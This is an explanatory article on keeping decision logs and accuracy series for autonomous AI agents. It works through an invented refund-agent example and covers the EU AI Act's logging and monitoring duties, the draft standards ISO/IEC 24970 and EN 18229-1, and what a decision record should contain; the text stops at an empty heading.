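# Decision logs and accuracy over time for autonomous AI systems

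## What decision logs and accuracy series are

A decision log is an ordered collection of records, one for each decision an AI system makes. Each record includes what information the system had, what it decided, which version of it was running, whose authority it acted under, and what happened afterwards. An accuracy series is a sequence of estimates, one per week or month, of how often the decisions were right. Organisations need both once they let an AI system act without a person checking each step. Such systems, which the industry calls agents, approve claims, move money, change bookings and edit software. They do this by calling tools, which are other programs that carry out actions at the AI model's request.

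A person who watches each step can stop a mistake before it takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that without that person, the software around the model has to do the checking. It has to limit what the agent can access, keep evidence of what the agent did, and allow someone to repair the result.

### The refund agent

The numbers from here on come from an invented example. A retailer uses an AI agent to decide 20,000 refund claims a week. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's message and the order history, then pays or refuses the refund. It approves 16,000 claims and denies 4,000. It wrongly approves 800 and wrongly denies 200, for a total of 1,000 errors a week, or 5% of claims. At the start of week 9, an employee changes the written instruction that tells the agent how to apply the refund policy. The error rate rises to 9%, or 1,800 wrong decisions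 a week.

The retailer cannot see these error rates. It sees claims, payments and some complaints, and has to work out the rest from its records.

### What counts as an autonomous decision

The UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, regulates automated decisions but does not define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the country's data protection regulator, interprets the word broadly as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Applying a rule that a human has already set does not qualify. For example, a machine that rejects a payment card because the business doesn't accept that type is only carrying out the business's earlier decision. But a lettings platform's system makes its own decision if it weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and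 payment behaviour and then blocks the lease.

By the same test, code that rejects every refund claim made more than 90 days after purchase applies the retailer's decision. The agent makes its own decision when it reads a customer's account of a broken kettle and concludes that the customer dropped it.

A decision is autonomous when no person takes a meaningful part in it. The ICO considers a person's part meaningful only if a trained reviewer considers the relevant data, has the authority to change the outcome, and steps in before the decision reaches the person it concerns. Designing the system or entering the data is not enough. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough either, because they leave some decisions unchecked. For example, an agent's refund decisions are still autonomous if a supervisor reads fifty of them every Friday, though that reading may be useful for estimating accuracy.

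The legal provisions cover only decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. Decision logs are useful more widely, because an agent can overpay a supplier or corrupt a database without deciding anything about a person.

### Logs, traces, telemetry and audit trails

Most software already produces records about how it runs, which are easy to mistake for a decision log. Telemetry is the broadest term for these records. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats for telemetry, defines it as data that a system emits about its behaviour. This includes metrics, which are numbers aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that fail.

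In programming, a log is a timestamped message from one component, such as a web server's record that it began to answer a request at 13:26. Programmers use these messages for debugging, but a message often lacks context, like which customer's request it belonged to. A trace provides that context by linking the timed steps of a single request across every service that handles it. The trace of one refund claim might contain a lookup in the order database, a call to the AI model and a call to the payment service.

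An audit trail is meant for readers who were not present for the events it records. One definition of *audit trail* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from inception to result.

| Record | Question it answers | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging log | What was this component doing at this moment? | The payment service timed out at 14:02 |
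| Trace | What path did this request take, and where did it slow down or fail? | Order lookup, model call, payment call, with the duration of each |
| Telemetry as a whole | How is the running system behaving? | Claims per hour, response times, share of failed calls |
| Audit trail | What happened from start to finish, under which rules and on whose authority? | The claim, the evidence the agent read, the instruction in force, the denial and the notice to the customer |

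A decision log is an audit trail in which each entry records a decision. Ordinary monitoring tools do not produce one by default, because they are built to keep services running. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) contrasts the usual measurements of processor, memory and network use with "decision lineage", a record of what the agent observed, which action it proposed, the result of the policy check, which tool ran and what happened as a result. Without this record, operators cannot establish why an agent acted or whether it had permission. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also requires the record to be sufficient to determine who was responsible for the action. In its comparison, observability tools, which collect and display telemetry, neither attribute responsibility nor protect the record from alteration. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production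 AI Agents*, calls for evidence designed from the start for auditors, regulators and incident responders, rather than "logging tagged for compliance".

Even a sufficient record does not make anyone answer for a decision. Shi and DiFranzo treat a log as evidence within a procedure in which somebody can question the responsible party, judge its conduct and require a correction. They looked for the parts of such a procedure in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, 4 clearly showed independent validation (a check on the result that does not rely on the agent's own account), 2 clearly showed a means of recovering from a wrong action, and 1 clearly showed a way for people to contest the action. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail and counted only what the documents disclose, so companies may well have controls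 that they do not publish. The counts suggest that developers describe recording what an agent did more readily than they describe the other parts of the procedure.

### Outcome labels, accuracy and the accuracy series

A system can run normally and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add the black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them. Similarly, when the refund agent wrongly approves a refund, the model responds, the payment goes through, and every step in the trace succeeds.

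To find such an error, the retailer needs an outcome label, a later judgement of whether a decision was right. The label may come from an event, such as a warehouse worker opening a returned parcel and finding it empty. It may also come from an employee who reviews the claim from scratch, or from a grader, an AI model that judges another system's decisions. Labels often arrive weeks after the decision, and many decisions never get one.

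Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right, and the figure means little without the standard of judgement and the population of decisions it covers. Measured against the refund policy, over all claims, the agent's accuracy in the first eight weeks is 95%. It makes 1,000 errors a week, but the error rate depends on which claims are counted. Each week the retailer should have paid 15,400 claims (the 15,200 correct approvals plus the 200 wrong denials) and refused the other 4,600. The agent denies only 1.3% of the claims it should pay, but it pays 17.4% of the claims it should refuse. An agent that approved every claim without reading it would be 77% accurate over all claims.

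Evaluators of AI models face a related ambiguity. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a selection from that universe. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Similarly, if the retailer's staff review 400 of the week's 20,000 refund decisions and find 384 of them right, they know that accuracy on those 400 was 96%, but they can only estimate it for the whole week.

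An accuracy series is a set of accuracy estimates for successive periods, made by the same method and each reported with its uncertainty. The natural unit is the cohort, which is all the decisions the agent made in one period, regardless of when their outcomes become known. If every refund decision eventually received a correct label, the weekly series would show 95% through week 8 and 91% from week 9. An average over the first twelve weeks would be 93.7%, which does not match the accuracy in any of those weeks or show when accuracy fell.

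### Joining decisions to outcomes

Suppose the retailer kept a flawless decision log but no outcome labels. After eight weeks the log would hold 160,000 records, and the 8,000 for wrong decisions would look exactly like the rest. In week 9 the log would show the new instruction taking effect. It might show nothing else unusual, since the numbers of approvals and denials can stay close to normal while more of them are wrong.

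If the retailer had the accuracy series but no log, it would see that accuracy had fallen by four percentage points, but it would not know which instruction had governed which claim. It could not tell whether the agent had changed or customers had begun to send harder claims. It also could not easily find the people it owed money to.

The retailer can fix this by attaching each outcome label to the record of the decision it applies to. It can then compare error rates under the old and new instructions, see which kinds of claim were decided less accurately, and reopen those claims. The comparison does not prove that the new instruction caused the fall in accuracy, because something else may have changed in the same week. The retailer can test whether it did, for example by running a set of old claims under both instructions.

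### Monitoring after deployment, and how it differs from an audit

Keeping these records is one part of what specialists call post-deployment monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, sorts the field into six categories, each with a guiding question:

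- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

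An accuracy series belongs under functionality, while a decision log fits more than one category. The retailer's compliance staff could use the log to check whether the agent followed the refund policy, and its security staff could search it for claims containing text written to manipulate the agent.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built the scheme from three virtual workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and, by the center's count, drew more than 250 participants. The review began with 23 papers and grew through citations and participants' suggestions until June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

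Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". The obstacles they collected under functionality apply directly to any accuracy series: a shortage of ground truth (reliable correct answers to compare with the system's), a lack of baselines and thresholds for action, difficulty in detecting gradual decline, and the work of tracking performance over long periods. The report is good evidence of what practitioners found lacking in mid-2025, but it did not test any monitoring method, and its literature search does not cover anything published since.

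Some workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report lists that among its open questions. For measuring accuracy, a workable way to distinguish them is by time. A point-in-time audit examines a system over a fixed scope on a fixed date. If an outside firm finds the refund agent 95% accurate in week 6, that finding is still true of week 6 but no longer describes the agent three weeks later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that a language model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same name, and calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

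Audits and monitoring can also work together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that assurance should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and that automated monitoring should continuously track whatever changes fastest, such as a system's configuration. Under that arrangement, the retailer's new instruction in week 9 would be a reason to question the week 6 finding, even before anyone had counted any extra errors.

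## Choosing which decisions to log, and what law and standards require

The refund agent takes many small steps on each claim, and its software can log a record at any step. The retailer must decide what one record represents before deciding how much to put in it.

### What one record stands for

The agent handles the claim about the broken kettle in two runs, because it has to wait for a photograph:

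- On Monday the AI model reads the customer's message and calls a tool to fetch the order history. It then calls a second tool to ask the customer for a photograph, and the run ends.
- On Tuesday the photograph arrives and a new run starts. The model examines it and calls two tools at once, one for the courier's delivery record and one for the warranty terms. It concludes that the customer dropped the kettle and calls a tool to enter the denial in the claims system. Last, it writes a notice to the customer and calls a tool to send it.

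A model call is one request to the AI model and its reply. A tool call is one use of a tool, and a task is one run from start to finish. The same claim produces between one and six records, depending on which of these the retailer counts.

| Unit | Records for this claim | Records a week if every claim went this way | Question the records answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 5 | 100,000 | What did the model receive, and what did it return? |
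| Tool call | 6 | 120,000 | What did the agent look up or change in other systems? |
| Task | 2 | 40,000 | Did the run finish, how long did it take and what did it cost? |
| Decision about a person | 1 | 20,000 | What did the customer get, and was that right? |

The unit also changes the error rate. Suppose each wrong decision comes from one faulty model call, such as a misread photograph. The agent's 1,000 weekly errors are then 1% of model calls, 2.5% of tasks and 5% of decisions. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per model call even though the retailer gets 5% of claims wrong.

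Some units leave decisions out altogether. If the retailer logged only calls to the payment service, it would have records of the 16,000 approvals and none of the 4,000 denials, because a denial involves no payment. The 200 customers whom the agent wrongly refused would not appear in the log. If the retailer logged tasks instead, the number of decisions in each record would depend on how someone set up the software. For example, if the software passed claims to the agent in batches of 50, one task record would cover 50 customers.

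The decision is the best main unit for measuring accuracy because outcome labels apply to whole decisions. If a returned parcel turns out to be empty, the retailer knows that the refund was wrong, but not which model call caused the error. To find the cause, it also needs records of the individual steps, each linked to the decision it contributed to. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends linking the steps of a complex decision, tracking how one agent's decisions influence another's, and noting where a person's input or approval affected the result.

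When an agent makes no decisions about people, the equivalent unit to log is an action that takes effect outside the agent, such as paying a supplier or changing a database.

### How much detail to keep

A short record of each decision takes little storage. Most of the storage goes to the supporting detail, such as the full text the model received, everything the tools returned, and any explanation the model wrote. How much of this detail to keep depends on four considerations.

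The first consideration in choosing which decisions to log is whether they can be reversed, because some mistakes can be repaired only from the record. If an agent overwrites a supplier's bank details, the company can restore the old ones only if it kept them. If the retailer wrongly denies a claim, it can still pay the customer as long as it can find the claim, but it will seldom get money back after a wrong approval.

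The second consideration is harm, or how much a plausible serious error would cost. A wrong decision about a laptop matters more than one about a kettle, but small errors add up. If a wrong approval costs £20 on average, the agent's 800 wrong approvals a week cost the retailer £16,000.

The third factor is a decision's legal effect. Customers who are refused a refund are more likely to complain or go to court than those who receive one, so the retailer needs to log denials in enough detail to explain and defend them.

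The only reason to keep less is volume, and recording less detail about each decision is safer than recording fewer decisions. If the retailer recorded only one decision in a hundred, its log would contain about 2 of the week's 200 wrong denials, and it could not find the other 198 customers. It could instead record every decision briefly and keep full detail for all denials, all expensive refunds and a random 5% of the remaining approvals. The random sample is important because four fifths of the agent's errors are wrong approvals, and customers who wrongly receive money do not complain. If all 16,000 approvals were for cheap refunds, the sample would give the retailer 800 detailed records a week, including about 40 wrong approvals.

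FINOS offers a ready-made scheme with four tiers.

| Tier | Recommended for | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Zero data retention | Low-stakes work under human oversight, or cases where a data leak is a bigger worry than a missing audit trail | Basic security logs and a written justification |
| 1: Basic flow reconstruction | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Inputs, times, tool calls and final decisions, in enough detail to reproduce what happened |
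| 2: Explicit reasoning generation | Significant business impact, regulated activities that require explanation, customer-facing decisions | Everything in Tier 1, plus reasons that the model writes before it calls a tool |
| 3: Comprehensive audit trail | High-risk financial transactions, fully autonomous systems, safety-critical uses | Everything in Tiers 1 and 2, plus full context, cryptographic protection and real-time monitoring |

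The categories overlap. The refund agent makes customer-facing decisions, which points to Tier 2, but it is also fully autonomous, which points to Tier 3. FINOS has no rule for such cases, but at a minimum it asks each organisation to document its risk analysis and the tier it chose for each use. Tier 0 relies on people to catch errors as they happen, so the retailer can't use it. If the retailer treated denials and small approvals as separate uses, it could reasonably put denials in Tier 2 or 3 and small approvals in Tier 1.

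The higher tiers cost more, partly because the model has to generate extra text, though FINOS gives no figures. If every claim went like the kettle claim, Tier 2 would mean up to 120,000 written explanations a week. Some suppliers hide their models' internal reasoning. FINOS cites OpenAI's o1 models as an example and concludes that organisations using such models cannot fully reach Tier 3. Even a complete explanation shows only what the model wrote about its decision, which may differ from what produced the decision. The tiers are practitioners' advice rather than the result of a trial.

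### Logging and monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging in Article 12 and monitoring in Article 72, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features). Others are parts of products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. A retailer in the EU would have to check its agent against both annexes. If neither covers it, the two articles do not bind the retailer, although they may still be a useful guide.

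If the agent did count as high-risk, the Act would divide the duties between a provider and a deployer. *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. If the retailer bought its agent from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the retailer the deployer. If the retailer built the agent for its own use, it would be both.

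Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, names three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification";
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market, under Article 72;
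- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation, under Article 26(5).

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The change that the retailer's employee made to the instruction in week 9 might qualify, but no one could assess that unless the log recorded the change.

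The article refers to events, not decisions, and specifies which events to log only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must at least cover when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. Separate rules set how long companies must keep their logs.

FINOS considers that its Tier 3 meets the basic requirement and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems under Annex III. For Tier 1, this is stricter than Article 12's wording requires. The article does not mention reasoning, and an automatic record of inputs, tool calls and outcomes could arguably serve all three purposes.

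Article 72 comes closer to requiring an accuracy series. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must set up and document a post-market monitoring system, in proportion to the risks, and use it to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, is to let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements address poor accuracy among other risks, so a provider could hardly evaluate compliance without measuring accuracy more than once. But the article does not specify an accuracy metric, how often to measure it or the level at which the provider must act. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, refers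 to finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that checked accuracy once a year would find that hard to do, since it could miss the refund agent's decline for months.

The data for this monitoring may come from deployers or other sources. In the refund case, the software firm would be legally responsible for the monitoring, but the retailer would hold the complaints, returned parcels and staff reviews that show which decisions were wrong. The firm would have to arrange to get this evidence, most obviously through its contract with the retailer.

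Article 12 does not apply yet. It is one of the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under Annex I. The legislators' main reasons were delays in producing standards and other guidance, and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements that must be monitored for compliance, begin to apply.

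In the amendment, the European Parliament and Council also removed the Commission's power under Article 72 to impose a common template for monitoring plans, so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that enters service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on this exemption may need to show what changed and when, so a record of changes has legal value. The provision gives no test for whether rewriting an agent's instructions is a significant change of design.

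### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft EN 18229-1

Technical standards are one way to fill in what the Act leaves open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

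Two standards on AI system logging are being developed, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international text was at the final-draft stage and the European text at the earlier enquiry stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, still listed both as under development. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests a 2026 edition, but describes the European version as a final draft. None of these sources confirms that ISO/IEC 24970 has been published.

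The openly readable text of ISO/IEC 24970 is a 2025 draft, available on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it carries a warning that its contents may change. Its central rule is that an organisation has to consider risk when it decides which events its system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The retailer might detect every claim in which the customer's account contradicts the courier's record, treat the contradiction as relevant only when the agent approves the claim anyway, and log the full detail only for refunds above £50.

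The level of logging can also vary over time. The 2025 draft gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack. By the same reasoning, the retailer could keep full detail on every claim for two weeks after any change to the agent's instructions.

The draft sorts logging triggers, the occasions when a system should write an entry, into three groups. The refund examples in the table are invented.

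| Group | Triggers in the 2025 draft | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes | A customer files a claim and the agent denies it |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | A monitoring program reports that approvals of electronics claims have doubled |
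| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | A supervisor overrides a denial |

Of these triggers, the outcome of a user request is the closest to a decision record. None of them covers evidence that arrives weeks later, such as the empty parcel, though an employee's correction of the refund could count as human oversight. A company that logged only these triggers might never attach the late evidence to the original decision.

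The draft has stricter requirements for documentation. Where applicable, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must also recommend how often and how widely to log, justify limits on logging due to privacy and storage capacity, and specify what the system does if logging fails, for example when the log's memory is full. An outsider reading it can at least challenge the company's choices. If the retailer kept no detail on small approvals, it would have to defend that choice in writing.

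EN 18229-1, the first part of a planned European standard on AI trustworthiness, connects this technical material to the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with implementation. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering association, the European draft covers implementing the log, using risk management to identify events, supporting post-market monitoring, choosing events for the deployer to watch, writing the instructions for use, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. Smith explains that the international and European committees deliberately divide the work under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, one of the European standards bodies, to avoid duplication. The international committee writes the technical specification. The European standard adds an annex that matches its clauses to the Act, which is the basis for the presumption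 of conformity.

That presumption depends on the European standards being ready in time. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for them, adopted exceptional measures to deliver the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers can therefore rely on a cited standard for quality management before they have one for logging.

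### Flexible rules or a fixed format

Neither the Act nor the available description of the two standards settles whether the kettle claim should produce one record or fourteen. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. The 2025 ISO draft defines a log entry only as the basic unit in a log, and an entry may capture an event, an input, an output, a decision or a piece of context. All four units in the kettle example would fit that description. The draft includes a sample data structure only as an illustration, and VDE confirms that the draft imposes no fixed format. The texts also don't set a share of decisions to record in full, a standard for judging whether a decision was right, or an acceptable error rate.

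Leaving so much open makes sense, partly because a refund agent and a medical scanner have few events in common, and a list long enough for both would add irrelevant entries to each one's log. According to the introduction to the ISO draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and this may change as users and conditions change. Logging can also slow a system down.

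But flexible rules let a company choose the evidence by which others will later judge it. A retailer that classed small approvals as low-risk could keep almost no detail on them, and justify this in its documentation, without knowing that they contain most of its errors. Flexibility also makes companies harder to compare, because a regulator that examines ten of them may have to learn ten formats and may need each company's help to do so. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules, they acknowledged that without timely standards and guidance, countries may also interpret and apply the requirements differently. Even one company's records can be hard to compare over time. If the retailer changed its logging triggers in the same week as the agent's instructions, a rise in recorded errors might come from either change.

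Companies need freedom to decide which tool outputs to keep and when to log more, but they need less freedom over facts common to every autonomous decision, such as when the system made it, which version was running and what the result was. Article 12 already sets a minimum for biometric identification, where each use follows much the same pattern. A similarly short list for other autonomous decisions, with everything else left to risk assessment, would let outsiders compare records with little extra work for companies. Whoever writes the list would first have to define a decision precisely enough that two companies handling the kettle claim would count it the same way.

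## What a decision record should contain

The decision record below covers the refund agent's denial of the broken kettle claim on Tuesday of week 9. The customer appealed, and three weeks later an employee reviewed the claim from scratch and found that the kettle had broken in transit.

### A complete record for one denied claim

```
LINKS
  Decision number      D-164512
  Claim and order      C-77120, order 41906 (kettle, £38)
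  Tasks                T-1 (Monday 2 March), T-2 (Tuesday 3 March)
  Steps                5 model calls and 6 tool calls, S-01 to S-11
  Other agents         none
AUTHORITY
  Agent                refund agent, copy 4
  Acting for           refunds team (owner: head of refunds)
  Limit                may pay or refuse claims of up to £200
INFORMATION GIVEN
  Customer             message M-1, photograph P-1
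  Order history        result of S-02, copy kept
  Courier record       "Outer box crushed", result of S-06, copy kept
  Warranty terms       version 6, result of S-07
VERSIONS LIVE
  AI model             model A, release of 15 January 2026
  Agent software       3.2.0
  Instruction          version 15, live since Monday 2 March, 09:00
  Refund policy        version 7
  Settings             temperature 0, six tools enabled
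DECISION
  Time                 Tuesday 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC
  Result               deny
  Policy clause        4.2, damage by the customer
  Confidence           0.91, the model's own estimate
  Stated reason        "The crack suggests the customer dropped the kettle."
EXECUTION
  S-09, 14:02:12       enter denial in claims system: success
  S-11, 14:02:15       send notice to customer: success
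  Payment              none
PEOPLE
  Before the decision  none
  Override             none
OUTCOME (added Tuesday 24 March)
  Label                wrong
  Basis                employee's full review after an appeal
  Finding              kettle broke in transit
  Correction           £38 paid, decision D-224731
```

The outcome arrives three weeks after the rest of the record, so the retailer adds it as a separate entry with the same decision number. The retailer keeps the customer's message, the photograph and the tool results in a separate store, where it can restrict access or remove personal details. The record contains a reference to each.

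### Who acted, and on whose authority

Along with the agent's name, a decision record should include the person or team the agent acted for, the limits they set, and any other agent that passed the work along. Without these details, the record identifies the software that acted but does not establish that it was allowed to act.

Suppose the retailer adds a chat agent that can promise refunds of up to £50 and passes those claims to the refund agent, which can pay up to £200. In Tallam's model of delegated authority, each step in a chain can only narrow the authority it received, so a claim that arrives through the chat agent has a £50 limit. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent caller. A £120 refund on such a claim would then look permitted, because the refund agent could have paid it on its own authority. Without the whole chain, the retailer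 cannot tell an unauthorised payment from one that was within limits but mistaken.

### What the agent was given

The record needs to include the information as the agent received it, because the same database may show something different later. In the kettle record, the courier's note about the crushed box was already there when the agent looked it up, so the agent gave the evidence too little weight. If the courier had added the note later, on Wednesday, the denial would still have been wrong, but because the data arrived too late. A reviewer with only a link to the courier's live record could not tell which had happened, since the note would appear either way by the time of the appeal.

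The same applies to documents. If the retailer changed its warranty terms in April and the record referred only to "warranty terms", a reviewer would judge a March decision against rules that the agent never saw.

### Which versions were live

An agent's behaviour depends on its AI model, the surrounding software, the written instruction, the policy, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends treating prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, with every change traceable to a person and a time. It recommends recording enough detail to tell when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in results, without requiring every minor setting.

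In the invented example, the week 9 fault occurred because version 15 of the instruction dropped a sentence that told the agent how to weigh the courier's notes against the customer's account. The agent began to blame customers for damage in transit and to pay claims that the courier's notes contradicted. Here is the relevant part of the kettle record with only the instruction version removed.

```
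VERSIONS LIVE
  AI model             model A, release of 15 January 2026
  Agent software       3.2.0
  Refund policy        version 7
  Settings             temperature 0, six tools enabled
```

All four lines match the records from week 8. An investigator comparing the two weeks would see that accuracy had fallen but would see no change in the agent, and would probably conclude that customers had begun to send harder claims. The missing field therefore makes the remaining evidence misleading.

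The time of each decision is a poor substitute for the instruction version. The retailer runs several copies of the agent, so even if the employee remembers editing the instruction early in March, the retailer would have to establish when each copy loaded the new text. If the employee saved the new wording over the old, nobody could run a set of past claims under both instructions to test whether the change caused the errors. Without the version in each record, the retailer would also have no reliable list of the people affected. From week 9 to week 12, the agent makes 80,000 decisions, of which 7,200 are wrong. If each record includes the version, an employee can select the claims decided under version 15, pick out those in which the courier noted damage, and reopen them first.

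### What it decided, and what then happened

The record should give the decision in the retailer's terms, such as "deny", and the policy clause the agent applied. Without the clause, a reviewer who disagrees with the decision cannot tell whether the agent chose the wrong clause or misapplied the right one.

A decision record should state the source of any confidence figure. The 0.91 in the kettle record is the model's own estimate, and nobody should read it as a 91% chance of being right until the retailer has compared many such figures with outcome labels. Without confidence figures, the retailer could not tell whether the agent's errors cluster among its less confident decisions, or whether sending those claims to an employee would have caught the errors.

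The outcome for the customer can differ from the agent's decision. In Tallam's design, the control software can pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, escalate it to a person, or narrow the agent's authority. Ordinary failures can also change the outcome. If the agent approves a £38 refund and the payment service times out, a record of the decision alone shows a correct approval even though the customer has not received the refund.

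The record should also show what people did and keep the agent's original decision when someone overrides it. Suppose supervisors correct 100 of the week's 200 wrong denials before the notices go out. If the log keeps only the final results, it contains 900 errors instead of 1,000, and the agent's error rate appears to be 4.5% rather than 5%. The retailer might then reduce the supervision that was correcting those errors. When a reviewer approves a decision, the record should include what they had on screen and how long they spent, because a name alone doesn't show that they examined the claim.

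### Which identifiers connect the record to others

Some faults appear only when several records are read together. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company, where each action is allowed on its own but the combination is not. Similarly, the refund agent could pay two £190 claims on the same order, each below its £200 limit. The order number in each record would reveal the duplicate.

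Identifiers also make it possible to label decisions with their outcomes. An empty parcel that comes back to the warehouse has a return number. If the retailer cannot match that number to a decision number, the error will be missing from the accuracy series.

### Refusals, expired approvals and actions not taken

A log that creates an entry only when an agent acts will omit permissions that were refused, expired or never used. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording the decision to grant or refuse permission, whether or not an action follows. The paper is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. One person submitted this first version, dated 13 August 2026, as input to a proposed working group. It draws on experience with a working authorisation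 system but reports no trial.

A decision record should state whether the agent was permitted to act, separately from its verdict on the claim. Suppose the agent decides that a customer should receive £250, but the software that controls access to the payment service blocks the payment because it exceeds £200. The decision log shows an approval and the payment log has no entry, so without a record of the refusal, a reader can't tell why the customer wasn't paid.

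Expired approvals cause a similar problem. A supervisor might authorise the £250 payment for 24 hours, but the agent's run crashes and the approval expires before the agent pays. If the retailer has records of the approval and its expiry, it can find the customer and pay. Otherwise the case looks the same as one that no supervisor approved.

Some claims never reach a decision because the agent asks for a photograph and the customer never sends it. B's rule is to write a record on entry to every state that someone may later need to reason about. Suppose 500 customers a week never send the photograph. The agent has in effect refused them, but its 95% accuracy covers only the 20,000 decided claims. Recording the start of the wait lets the retailer count these customers, but as B acknowledges, it does not show that anyone is making progress on their claims.

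When a waiting period has a deadline, B requires the record to include the rule that produced it, and the rule must exist before the work starts. A reviewer needs the rule, such as "twice the time customers normally take to reply", to judge whether 17 March was a fair deadline for the photograph. B cites a measurement from a mailing list in which too short a deadline cut off roughly three quarters of long-running work. In an audit log, such a deadline would produce many apparent violations by parties that were working normally.

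A recorded refusal is strong evidence that an action did not happen only if the action was impossible without permission. B therefore requires the record to state whether the component that decides also enforces the decision. If a payment service can send money without approval, a payment may have gone through even though its record is marked "refused".

For permitted actions, a log must also show that permission came before the action. Matching records from the agent and the payment service confirm what happened but not the order. One solution is a single-use code that is created when permission is granted and that the payment service must receive before it pays. Without that or other reliable evidence of order, B recommends giving the record the weaker label "correspondence-only". These measures do not cover a system that never asks for permission.

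### Two logging formats compared

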